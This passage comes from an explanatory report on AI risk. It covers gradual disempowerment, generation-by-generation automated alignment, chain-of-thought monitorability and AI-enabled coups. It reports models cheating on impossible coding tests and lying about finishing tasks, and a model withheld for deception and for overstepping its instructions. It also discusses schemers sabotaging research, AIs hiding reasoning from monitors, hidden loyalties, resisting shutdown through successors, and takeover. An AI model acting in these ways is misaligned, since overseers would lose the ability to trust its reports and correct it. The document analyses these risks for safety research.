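Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years. The 2040 scenario is a plausible story about a collapse, but it gives much less reason to think the collapse would be permanent.

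### Whether people can wait until the problem is visible

Davidson thinks the slowness of gradual disempowerment is a reason to leave most of the work on it until later. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and a powerful opponent will be trying to defeat any response. A gradual loss of influence has no such opponent, and people could watch it begin, understand it much better than they do now, and use advanced AI to help fix it.

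They would also have strong reasons to act, since everyone would stand to lose. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the others for cheating.

Krueger replies that competition could defeat even people who see exactly what is happening. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards. Once some leaders had taken that deal, others would have to take it too or lose their power much sooner. Davidson objects that this story assumes misaligned AI, because otherwise leaders could hand power to AI that represented their interests. Krueger answers that safe AI may perform so much worse that competitors won't use it, even if someone knows how to build it.

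Leaders might also fail to agree on how to share the benefits of cooperating. Suppose two countries would get 10 each if they kept racing, but would have 100 to share if they stopped. Both would be better off with any split that gave each more than 10. But if one demanded 70 and the other refused to accept less than 50, they might keep racing.

Davidson describes another obstacle while making the best case he can against his own view. To check that a rival's AI would keep an agreement, a country's AI might have to inspect the rival's code and training data. The rival would refuse, because it couldn't be sure that the inspecting AI wouldn't pass secrets to its own country.

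The most serious reply is that people become less able to act as their situation gets worse, even though they have more reason to. Duvenaud compares this to old age, when people often lose influence long before they die because they leave work and fall out of touch.

Suppose the harm becomes obvious in year 15, governments need five years to respond, and people lose the power to enforce a reform in year 18. The response would come two years too late. If better monitoring revealed the harm in year 10, the response would come with three years to spare. Davidson's case for waiting therefore depends on clear evidence arriving well before people lose that power, and slow change doesn't guarantee this.

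Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that people would notice their loss of influence only once it was irreversible. In his simulation, institutions lose the capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if they adopt standard protections. But these figures depend on the feedback loops he built into the simulation, so they are weak evidence about real institutions.

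### Conflict and resistance

In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback one-sidedly, leaving out how growing harm provokes growing efforts to stop it.

How people respond to AI depends on what they believe about it, even if they are wrong. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it will. Similarly, workers might organise against AI because they blame it for layoffs that bad management caused.

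Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Jedlička expects them to face an opposing bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI.

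He also doubts that the decline would be the same everywhere. The European Union's labour protections might soften the effects of job losses, while China's government could tightly control how companies use AI. If some countries kept people in charge, people elsewhere could see more easily what they were losing.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology exists, so a widely believed prediction of disaster might help prevent the disaster.

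His examples only weakly support the hope that resistance would work. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes are more promising, but they work because employers need the strikers, and AI could remove that need. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the harm is smallest and hardest to see.

Jedlička accepts that a gradual decline could continue for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a government could then suppress it and preserve the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since having escaped earlier technological traps doesn't mean societies will escape this one. His critique makes a smooth, peaceful decline seem less likely, but the conflict he expects could end with people either regaining influence or losing it faster.

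### What happened to kings

Kulveit's example of the British monarchy is awkward for both sides of this argument.

After Parliament defeated and executed Charles I, the monarchy returned in 1660 under Charles II, who had to accept further restrictions. James II also tried to defy Parliament and lost his throne to a successor who gave up much of the Crown's power. In the next century, George III lost the American colonies over a dispute about taxes.

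These kings noticed that they were losing power, and several fought to keep it, so their history is poor evidence that a decline would go unnoticed. But it also counts against Davidson's view, because they lost power anyway. The return of the monarchy in 1660 reversed the decline, but Parliament gained the upper hand again less than 30 years later. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the landowners who lost influence in the industrial revolution could also see what was happening.

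Aristocrats lost power through ideas as well as force. Most of the best writers were commoners, and even the French court read Voltaire, because few defenders of the aristocracy were as witty. Some aristocrats were sincerely persuaded to give up power. AI could likewise persuade people to give up power, but it would also make good writing cheap, so a group responsible for only 1% of spending on AI content might still make a case for human control that people enjoyed reading.

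*Is democracy a fad* describes a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about when elites resist democracy. Elites resist because they would lose power and have to live under policies that commoners preferred, but they resist less if they fear those policies less. Parliament's demands immediately took money and authority from kings. AI that made its owners richer every year, by contrast, would give them much less reason to resist, so a handover could be hardest to stop when it is most comfortable for them.

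### Signs in people's conversations with AI

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors looked for signs that AI was weakening people's judgement. They used AI to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for those that might leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to hand over important personal decisions. Conversations rarely show what people go on to think or do, so the study mainly measured the potential for harm.

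Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Severe potential for the other two harms was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

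The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, especially around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right.

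Users rated these conversations more positively than average. Ratings were also above average where users had clearly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret. People seem to notice when they have sent a message they wish they hadn't, but may be quite happy with a false belief. A company that trained its AI on such ratings could make the problem worse without receiving many complaints.

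These results don't establish that society as a whole is losing influence. The study covered one company's AI and looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow users over time or compare them with similar people who didn't use AI. Friends, newspapers and horoscopes also mislead people. And people can understand the world well but have no influence over how it is run.

AI's effect on a collective decision also depends on whether its effects on individuals push in the same direction. If AI misled half its users in one direction and half in the other, many people would be worse informed but an election result might not change. If it changed one vote in 100, always in the same direction, it could decide a close election even though no single conversation looked alarming.

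Reliance on AI may matter more as it builds up over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. In his model, e is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. It changes each round according to

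e(next) = (1 − d)e + c(1 − e),

where c is how strongly the AI's messages build reliance and d is how quickly reliance fades. If c is 0.08, d is 0.02 and e starts at zero, the person follows the advice 52% of the time after ten rounds and eventually about 80% of the time.

Oberman shows that an AI rewarded for users' approval may gain from building reliance only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the AI's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A safety test that used only short sessions could therefore miss the problem. The model is theoretical and leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, but it gives a good reason to measure reliance repeatedly.

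### Jobs and labour's share of income

Data on pay cover the whole of society, but it is hard to tell how much of any change is due to AI. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, US workers received 52.8% of the value of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows a further decline in the third quarter, when the share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier. (These figures cover businesses outside farming, so they aren't directly comparable with the figure of around 60% of GDP in *Gradual Disempowerment*.)

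Much of the decline in workers' share of US income came before today's AI. Fortune (2026) put the average share for this decade at 55.6%, already more than eight points below the level in 2000. The economist Gregory Daco mainly blames a decade of automation, capital spending, and slower hiring by companies that overstaffed during the pandemic, according to Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026).

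The latest annual fall is about twice the 0.7% average since 2000, which might be an early effect of AI. But the figures are noisy and subject to revision. The Indeed Hiring Lab reported a share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, which was later revised to 53.7%. That revision is almost half the size of a typical annual fall over the past year.

Even if AI caused a large fall in workers' share of income, that would not by itself mean that humanity was losing influence, because most of the rest goes to people who own businesses and other assets. Such a fall would fit Davidson's expectation that economic power will become concentrated among fewer people.

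Call centres are a more direct test, since their work is an obvious target for chatbots. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that offshore call-centre employment was still growing. One possible reason is that AI translation makes it easier to hire people in other countries, just as an early translation tool on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%.

Another explanation is that AI isn't yet good enough to replace the workers, in which case the growth could end as AI improves. Growth offshore also doesn't show that call-centre workers everywhere are keeping their jobs, because cheaper offshore labour could replace workers in rich countries even if the total number of jobs barely changed.

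### Measurements that could give early warning

Pay, employment and satisfaction could all look healthy while people lost the ability to change what institutions do. Measuring that ability directly would give earlier warning.

| What to measure | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of household income | Wages shrink, and most households have few investments to replace them | A low wage share could be harmless if ownership were widespread |
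| How well staff work without AI | They can no longer do essential tasks or explain decisions | Some lost skills may no longer matter |
| How often staff catch errors planted in AI recommendations | They approve more and more of the errors | Staff may be more careful if they know about the test |
| Public challenges to decisions made with AI | People win fewer cases that independent reviewers think they should win | Only people with time and money may bring a challenge |
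| Recovery from blackouts, cyberattacks and market crashes | Similar shocks take longer to repair | Severe shocks are rare and never quite alike |

The most practical early test for a loss of human influence may be to plant errors in an AI system's decisions and count how many the human reviewers catch. Suppose staff at a benefits office catch 80 out of 100 in the first year and 30 out of 100 in the fifth, while the office processes claims faster and claimants become happier. Human review would be turning into a formality, even though the usual measures were improving.

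Researchers could learn more about individual users by following volunteers for several years and comparing them with people who rarely use AI. Sharma and his co-authors published their classification instructions, so other AI companies could check whether their products show the same pattern.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She doesn't say what level of harm should trigger action. Governments would need to set that threshold in advance, because companies that had come to depend on AI would have strong reasons to argue that each new warning sign was harmless.

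The most direct way to test whether a loss of influence can be reversed is to reverse part of it temporarily. A hospital or ministry could periodically hand an important process back to people for a week, with AI ready to step in if anyone was at risk. If the staff couldn't manage, the organisation would know that its right to turn off the AI was of little practical use. These tests are most useful if they start while people can still do the work, because the early results provide a baseline for later ones.

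## Why alignment may have to be solved again for each AI generation

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI did its assigned job. People may also have to solve alignment again for each generation of AI, because AI companies keep replacing their systems with more capable ones. Cotra's plan for crunch time relies on each generation to help align the next. The leading companies have similar plans because they fear that humanity would otherwise be "left in the dust", as Greenblatt puts it in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*

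*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a chain that starts with Agent 0, an AI that isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly working towards a hidden goal. Human researchers and many copies of Agent 0 work out how to align Agent 1 and estimate the chance that Agent 1 is scheming. If that chance is low enough, they put Agent 1 to work, partly on doing the same job for Agent 2.

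AI does more of the research at each step. Early on, people choose the goals and judge what the experiments mean. Later, AI invents the methods and the measures of success and writes much of the safety assessment, while people act more like a funder reviewing the results of a grant.

If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, the older one might be able to do the alignment research that the newer one requires. But several things may change between them.

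| What may change | Why an earlier success might not carry over |
|---|---|
| The training method | A safeguard that works on one design may fail on another. For example, reading an AI's written reasoning helps less if a new design can do more without writing it down |
| People's ability to check the work | A stronger AI can produce research that human experts can't follow, or more of it than they can read |
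| Opportunities to cause harm | People may give a more capable AI more access and less supervision, so a flaw that was once harmless could become dangerous |
| The goals passed on | The older AI helps to choose the training data and tests, so its own flaws could end up in its successor |

Using each AI generation to align the next could fail in three ways. A scheming agent could sabotage the research so that its successors are misaligned too. Researchers could realize that they haven't found a way to align the next agent, which would be a catastrophe only if the company went ahead anyway. Or unnoticed mistakes in the research could make a misaligned AI look safe.

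### How small risks add up

If each of 20 successive AI generations has an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic alignment failure, the probability that all 20 avoid one is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. The risk over the whole chain is therefore about 33%.

If the chance instead halves with each generation, because alignment methods improve faster than the problem gets harder, the total risk is just under 4%, and adding more generations would barely change it. If all 20 generations depend on one method, with a 2% chance of a fatal flaw that would show up immediately, the total risk is 2%.

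| How the chance of failure behaves | Risk over 20 generations |
|---|---|
| 2% each time, independently | 33% |
| 2% at first, then halves each time | just under 4% |
| A single 2% chance of a flaw that every generation shares | 2% |
| A 10% chance that the method is unreliable, in which case each generation has a 20% chance of failing | 10% |
| 0.1% at first, then rises by a quarter each time | 30% |

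The first four rows all give the next generation a 2% chance of failure, yet the highest total risk is more than 16 times the lowest. So a dispute about the safety of the whole chain is a dispute about whether errors persist, shrink or share a cause.

A good safety record only sometimes helps to settle this. In the fourth row, ten generations without a failure would suggest that the method was probably reliable, and the risk from the eleventh would be only about 0.2%. But this holds only if an unreliable method could have caused a catastrophe in those ten generations. If the first ten systems were too weak to do much harm, their record would be very little evidence about the eleventh.

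### Why one success might carry forward

The main argument that errors will shrink comes from Christiano. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* explains his starting point, which is that an agent usually prefers to build agents that share its own preferences. If it has a slightly distorted idea of what people want, its successors are likely to inherit the distortion and may add to it. A corrigible agent, however, is one that accepts correction, which includes letting people change its goals or turn it off. It prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly itself.

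For example, an AI might wrongly care more about finishing research quickly than about getting it right. If it built a successor to share its preferences, the successor would be hasty too. A corrigible AI that noticed this preference in itself would report it, let its developers decide how careful the successor should be, and help them train it that way.

In a simple model, each generation adds one unit of error to the AI's idea of what people want. With no correction, the total is 20 units after 20 generations. If each generation also removes half of the error it inherits, the total never reaches two. If each generation instead makes the inherited error 10% larger, the total after 20 generations is about 57. So the first AI wouldn't have to be perfect, provided that each generation removed a good share of the errors it inherited.

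Christiano calls this a "basin of attraction", because a system that starts close enough to full corrigibility should move closer, as a ball rolls towards the bottom of a bowl. The most dangerous errors are those that make an AI resist correction, because they put it outside the basin. These errors can be hard to see, since an AI could let people turn it off after building a copy that would resist shutdown. Nayebi's (2026) formal requirements for corrigibility therefore include "corrigible progeny", which requires that any successors an AI builds also obey commands to shut down.

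*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that the basin image is an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand what went wrong and design a fix. Corrigibility matters because an AI without it has reasons to interfere with that work. This correction is useful because, although a corrigible AI will let people repair it, somebody still has to find the fault, and the AI may be wrong about its own faults. In the model above, the share of inherited error that each generation removes depends on how well people and AI can find that error.

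### When people could hand the work over

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 post from an AI safety research group, extends Christiano's idea to AI that would do nearly everything, including developing and aligning its successors, making strategic decisions and dealing with outside dangers such as rival AI projects and terrorists. The hope is that this AI will be in a "Basin of Good Deference", meaning that it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that the AIs it builds are more so. It would remain corrigible to some group of people, who would keep control of long-term decisions about values.

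Corrigibility alone would not be enough, because an obedient AI with poor judgement could build something dangerous by mistake. The post therefore suggests that the AI should roughly match the best human experts in safety research and in judgement about uncertain questions. It would also have to stay aligned while it did the equivalent of decades of human work and learned more about its own situation.

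Redwood Research recommends handing over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the task requires. Weaker AI is easier to oversee and less likely to scheme, and it might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. It could then spend a long time, by its own standards, deciding whether to build anything smarter.

The AI would not have unlimited time, though. If a rival will reach the next level of capability in six months and making that level safe takes nine, the AI has to gain three more months or accept more risk. The post describes a version of the safety tax, the extra work needed to keep each new AI trustworthy, which might be negligible or ten times the work needed to make the AI more capable. According to the post, this tax should eventually become small, and the AI could gain time through agreements with other countries.

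The post puts the AI's chance of managing these risks, given a good start, at perhaps over 90%, even with a lead of only about a month. It also tentatively suggests that making AI safe and useful for a month of expert-level work is harder than extending that to a decade. If so, most of the risk in the chain comes at the first handover, as the crunch-time view predicts.

But the estimate is a judgement, and it applies only after a good start. The post mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming, which it considers a large part of the problem. It also says that nobody knows how easy the basin is to reach or exactly how it works, and that taking more time would be much better than rushing the handover.

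### Whether AI can do the research

People can get AI help with alignment research without handing all of it over. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), focuses on AI that can safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts, perhaps with people still checking its work. He argues that building such an AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence without AI help could build this AI first. They would then have far more help with the remaining work.

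Carlsmith says success requires that people can evaluate the research, that they prevent scheming or get good work out of AI that is scheming, and that they provide enough time, data, computing power and staff.

He considers scheming especially awkward because a scheming AI could deliberately do bad research or hide how good it was. An AI that wasn't scheming could also fail, by telling its evaluators what they wanted to hear or by cheating on the test. Sometimes the evaluators might not be able to judge an AI's work.

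Alignment research is usually harder to evaluate than capabilities research, but some of it resembles normal science, where researchers who doubt a result can run another experiment. Other alignment research is closer to philosophy, where people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right and have a poor record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for checking the rest.

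One such method would test whether good behaviour extends from easier tasks to harder ones. For example, researchers who could check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3, could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that an AI trained on level 2 could be trusted at level 3. The method fails if the AI is scheming, because it might behave well only on problems that people can check.

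*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by AISI researchers, is more pessimistic, even about experimental work. Someone still has to decide which behaviours to look for, what a strange result means and how far it applies to a stronger model. An AI might also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

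Training can make these mistakes harder to find, because if reviewers reward research that looks right to them, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones they miss. AI already makes some of these errors openly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about finishing such tasks in 29% of samples. Both models have since been superseded, and people can often catch cheating of this kind. Cheating would be harder to catch in a long argument about whether the next AI is safe.

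Test results are also hard to combine, because the tests may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI is scheming, and it passes ten tests, each of which would miss a scheming AI half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.01%. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, and so succeed or fail together, the chance falls only to about 5%. In that case, a company that treated the tests as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of nearly 500.

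Errors of this kind are especially likely when copies of one AI do all the research, because they share the same training. The errors could also pass from each generation to the next, for example if an early agent invented a flawed measure of honesty and later agents trained their successors to score well on it.

Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment research, a mistaken conclusion could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone had a chance to correct the mistake. Carlsmith similarly contrasts these stakes with those of capabilities research, where a company that gets something wrong can usually try again.

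Carlsmith's order of work still seems sensible, because a lot of checkable research would be valuable even if some important questions remained. But someone would still have to make a final judgement about whether the next AI is safe, and the AISI researchers think there is no reliable method for doing that yet.

### The first AI that could overpower people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that success in aligning earlier AI systems would not carry over to the first one able to overpower people. People can find and fix faults in the earlier systems, but a serious fault in that one could be fatal, because the AI could stop them from fixing it. All the testing therefore has to happen before AI gains this ability, while the methods have to work afterwards. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly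 on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

On this view, some steps in the chain are more dangerous than others. Suppose the first 12 generations are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the thirteenth has a 25% chance of causing one, and each of the last seven has a 1% chance. The total risk is about 30%, close to the 33% from 20 generations with a 2% risk each. But more than four fifths of it comes from the thirteenth generation, and the 12 successes before it would have given no warning.

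Yudkowsky and Soares don't spread the danger evenly, but they place its peak later, at the end of crunch time or soon after. In Cotton-Barratt's similar account, risk peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence. People would still have to prepare before then, so efforts to reduce the risk could still have the most effect during crunch time.

The change may be less sudden than the probe comparison suggests, because security, monitoring and trustworthy AI systems could all make a takeover harder. If each system were only slightly stronger than the last, tests on one would be good evidence about the next, unless the AI were waiting for an opportunity to take over. Such an AI might behave equally well in every generation until a takeover could succeed, and then behave very differently even though its abilities had barely changed.

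The AISI researchers point out that people can test alignment methods reliably only on AI weaker than themselves, where the danger is low and they can often see what has gone wrong. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote their paper, told Tom Reed on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he saw no compelling evidence that the plans would keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI, which he thought could be complete within two or three years.

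Corrigibility might help with this transition, because an AI that truly wanted to remain correctable would not use its new power to resist correction. Max Harms, who broadly shares Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism, told Wiblin that developers who insist on going ahead should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. Researchers had usually tried to add it to some other goal, such as curing cancer, but that other goal could give the AI a reason to resist being turned off before it had finished. Harms considers his own proposal very risky too, but thinks it might improve the odds.

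### Evidence from successive OpenAI models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

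OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra good enough to release, but its successor failed to meet the company's standard less than a month later. This is direct evidence that acceptable alignment in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next, even when the same company builds both. It also fits the worry that skills that make an AI more useful when working on its own can make its faults more serious.

But the tests also let OpenAI find the problem and cancel the release. Seven weeks later, on 17 November, it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. So the failure did not break the chain of AI generations, and developers may have learned something from it. We can't tell from the release alone whether they removed the underlying problem or produced a model that was better at passing the tests.

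How reassuring this is depends on how many problems the tests miss. If one generation in three has a serious alignment flaw and the tests catch 90% of them, about 3.3% of generations pass with an undetected flaw. Over 20 generations, the chance of missing at least one flaw is about 49%. If the tests catch 99%, that chance falls to about 6%. Not every missed flaw would cause a catastrophe, but a company that keeps finding flaws needs tests that miss very few of them.

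The stakes also differ between models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. A model that is better at improving AI could also pass more of its own faults to its successors, even if it is only used inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the day after the launch, accordingly includes alignment tests and close monitoring for models that only its own staff use.

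### Reasoning that AI doesn't write down

One way to check an AI is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. An AI that plans to cheat may reveal the plan there even if its answer looks innocent. This check becomes less useful if the AI can do hard work without writing its reasoning down, or can control what the text reveals.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to reason without writing it down and their ability to control the reasoning they write. Base models that were better at predicting text could do more unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding success, and training on text from other models could both make models better at controlling their written reasoning.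 The researchers treat these abilities as imperfect stand-ins for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning.

These findings directly link progress in AI to a loss of oversight. Better text prediction is one of the main things companies pay for, and producing text is one of the main ways older models help train newer ones. A safeguard could therefore weaken with each generation even if nobody intended it to.

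Tests of released models suggest that this has begun. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report that when GPT-6 Astra misbehaved, its written reasoning contained less evidence of the misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI easy to monitor had weakened across the models AISI tested before release, some faster than AISI had expected.

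People can still watch what an AI does, whatever it writes. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies commonly use one advanced AI to watch another. Two models with similar training might share the same blind spots. Less visible reasoning gives people less evidence about whether an AI is aligned, which makes it harder to know which row of the earlier table describes the real chain. It doesn't mean that the AI is less aligned.

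Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning contains more information about its final answer. The method doesn't train the model to satisfy a particular monitor, since that could teach the model to hide things from the monitor. It helped with all three models they tested whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor. It also made unsafe answers easier to predict in models that hadn't been altered this way.

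These were test models, so the method might work less well on an AI that can do far more of its reasoning without writing it down. Researchers could track this if companies published how much each new model can do without written reasoning. draganover (2026) urges companies to do so in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, and OpenAI has begun to. Even if the extra training works on the strongest models, developers will probably have to repeat it and check the results for every new model.

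## Concentration of power when AI obeys its owners

If developers aligned each new model so that it reliably did what its owners wanted, AI would be unlikely to seize power for itself. But some owners could still use it to take power from everyone else. Alignment might even make this more likely, because people planning a coup would no longer have to worry that their AI might turn on them.

People with big plans have always needed other people to carry them out. Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. If a leader's plans are outrageous enough, some of the people they rely on will refuse to help, warn others or deliberately work slowly. Obedient AI could do the same work without resisting in any of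 these ways.

Suppose a plot needs the help of 20 officials, each with an independent 90% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do so is about 12%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance rises to about 59%.

### How coups work without AI

Real officials and soldiers don't decide independently. Tom Davidson discussed this in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. On Singh's account, soldiers don't want to fight one another and mostly try to end up on the winning side, so people staging a military coup try to convince the army that they have already won. They seize a radio station, announce their victory and hope that nobody contradicts them. Another common tactic is to gather the generals, tell them that everyone in the room supports the coup, and see whether anyone objects. A coup might succeed with the support of a tenth of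 the army, even if most of the rest would prefer the old government.

In an executive coup, someone who already leads the country gradually removes the limits on their power, for instance by filling the courts and legislature with loyal supporters. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Mature democracies have had almost no military coups, but he thinks they are more vulnerable to executive ones.

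New rulers also need the country to keep working. After one military coup in Ghana, people throughout society were so dissatisfied that the officers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. Sufficiently capable AI could replace the workers and officials whose cooperation those officers lacked.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make coups easier.

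A government could openly build AI that is loyal to its leader. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would struggle to get their help with a coup. But Davidson told AXRP that it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. AI could also replace civil servants. Leaders now have to give their human supporters a justification they can accept, which limits how openly they can grab power, but they might not have to justify themselves to AI.

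AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to work normally while secretly serving a person or small group. Company leaders, a foreign government or a faction within the state might try to arrange this. If the AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armies and ministries could end up using AI with the same loyalty without knowing it. This is like the scheming discussed in the previous section, except that the AI's hidden goal is to serve a particular person or group. Tests that can detect either problem should therefore help to detect the other.

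Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed even if only 10% of military AI secretly supported it, as long as the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's. Executive coups often involve long struggles in which both sides make mistakes. Opponents of Venezuela's president briefly detained him, for example, but he returned to office and won another election. Superhuman advice could decide such a struggle if only one side had it. With a large enough advantage, the group might also hack an opponent's weapons or secretly build its own.

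History gives good evidence that a small group can seize power when everyone else stands aside. The evidence that AI could supply the necessary strategy or force is much weaker, because nobody has tried using it that way. Even a successful coup in the most powerful country would not give the winners control of the world.

### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks that power could become extremely concentrated even if nobody stages a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she argued that AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants more work done today has to find willing people with the right skills, and very large organisations are hard to coordinate. With capable AI, the billionaire could pay for more computing power and run more copies of the AI. Those copies could earn money to pay for more copies, or help to win political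 favours.

Hadshar said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time. Some companies would have a lot of influence, but probably no more than powerful companies have had before. She worries about AI that can do most or all human work, which would leave most people with nothing valuable to withhold. Unlike a scenario in which humanity in general loses influence, this would leave some people firmly in charge.

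People might also find it harder to understand what was happening. If events moved quickly, journalists, judges and legislators might have to rely on AI to keep up. Its advice could favour the company that made it, either because the company wanted this or because nobody had checked. AI companies might keep their most important work secret. The people who controlled the best AI could also use it to lobby each legislator individually.

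Hadshar describes how this might look in the United States. Elections continue, but party insiders choose the candidates with help from AI made by big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete mainly by offering better payments from the state. Most people are getting richer and happy with the arrangement. A small group decides foreign policy and what the country invests in.

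Qureshi questioned why people whose ancestors had fought for the vote would let anyone take away their political power. Hadshar expects the vote to matter less rather than be abolished. Qureshi also asked why people would trust AI if they knew it might be biased. Hadshar replied that people already believe much of what they read on the internet. People might stop using AI that was obviously unreliable, so a subtle bias could do more damage.

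This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. 80,000 Hours describes interference with public understanding as the least studied of the dynamics that could concentrate power, and it is unclear how much better than people AI can become at persuasion.

### When each route is most dangerous

| Route to power | When it could succeed | Does one group need a large lead in AI? |
|---|---|---|
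| A leader removes checks on their power and uses AI to replace reluctant officials | Perhaps before human-level AI, as governments automate more of their work | No, controlling the state's own AI could be enough |
| A group uses far better AI to defeat its opponents | During rapid progress, when a lead can grow fastest | Yes |
| AI with a hidden loyalty helps its secret master | Possibly years after someone creates the loyalty | Not necessarily, though a lead would make the loyalty harder for others to detect |
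| A leader orders an automated army to seize power | After machines have replaced many soldiers, perhaps years after human-level AI | No |
| A few very rich people gain control over important decisions | Over years or decades, as AI replaces workers | Only if one country or company has to become richer than all the others together |
| People can no longer tell who is making the decisions | Gradually, perhaps starting before human-level AI | No, but a few companies might have to supply most people's AI |

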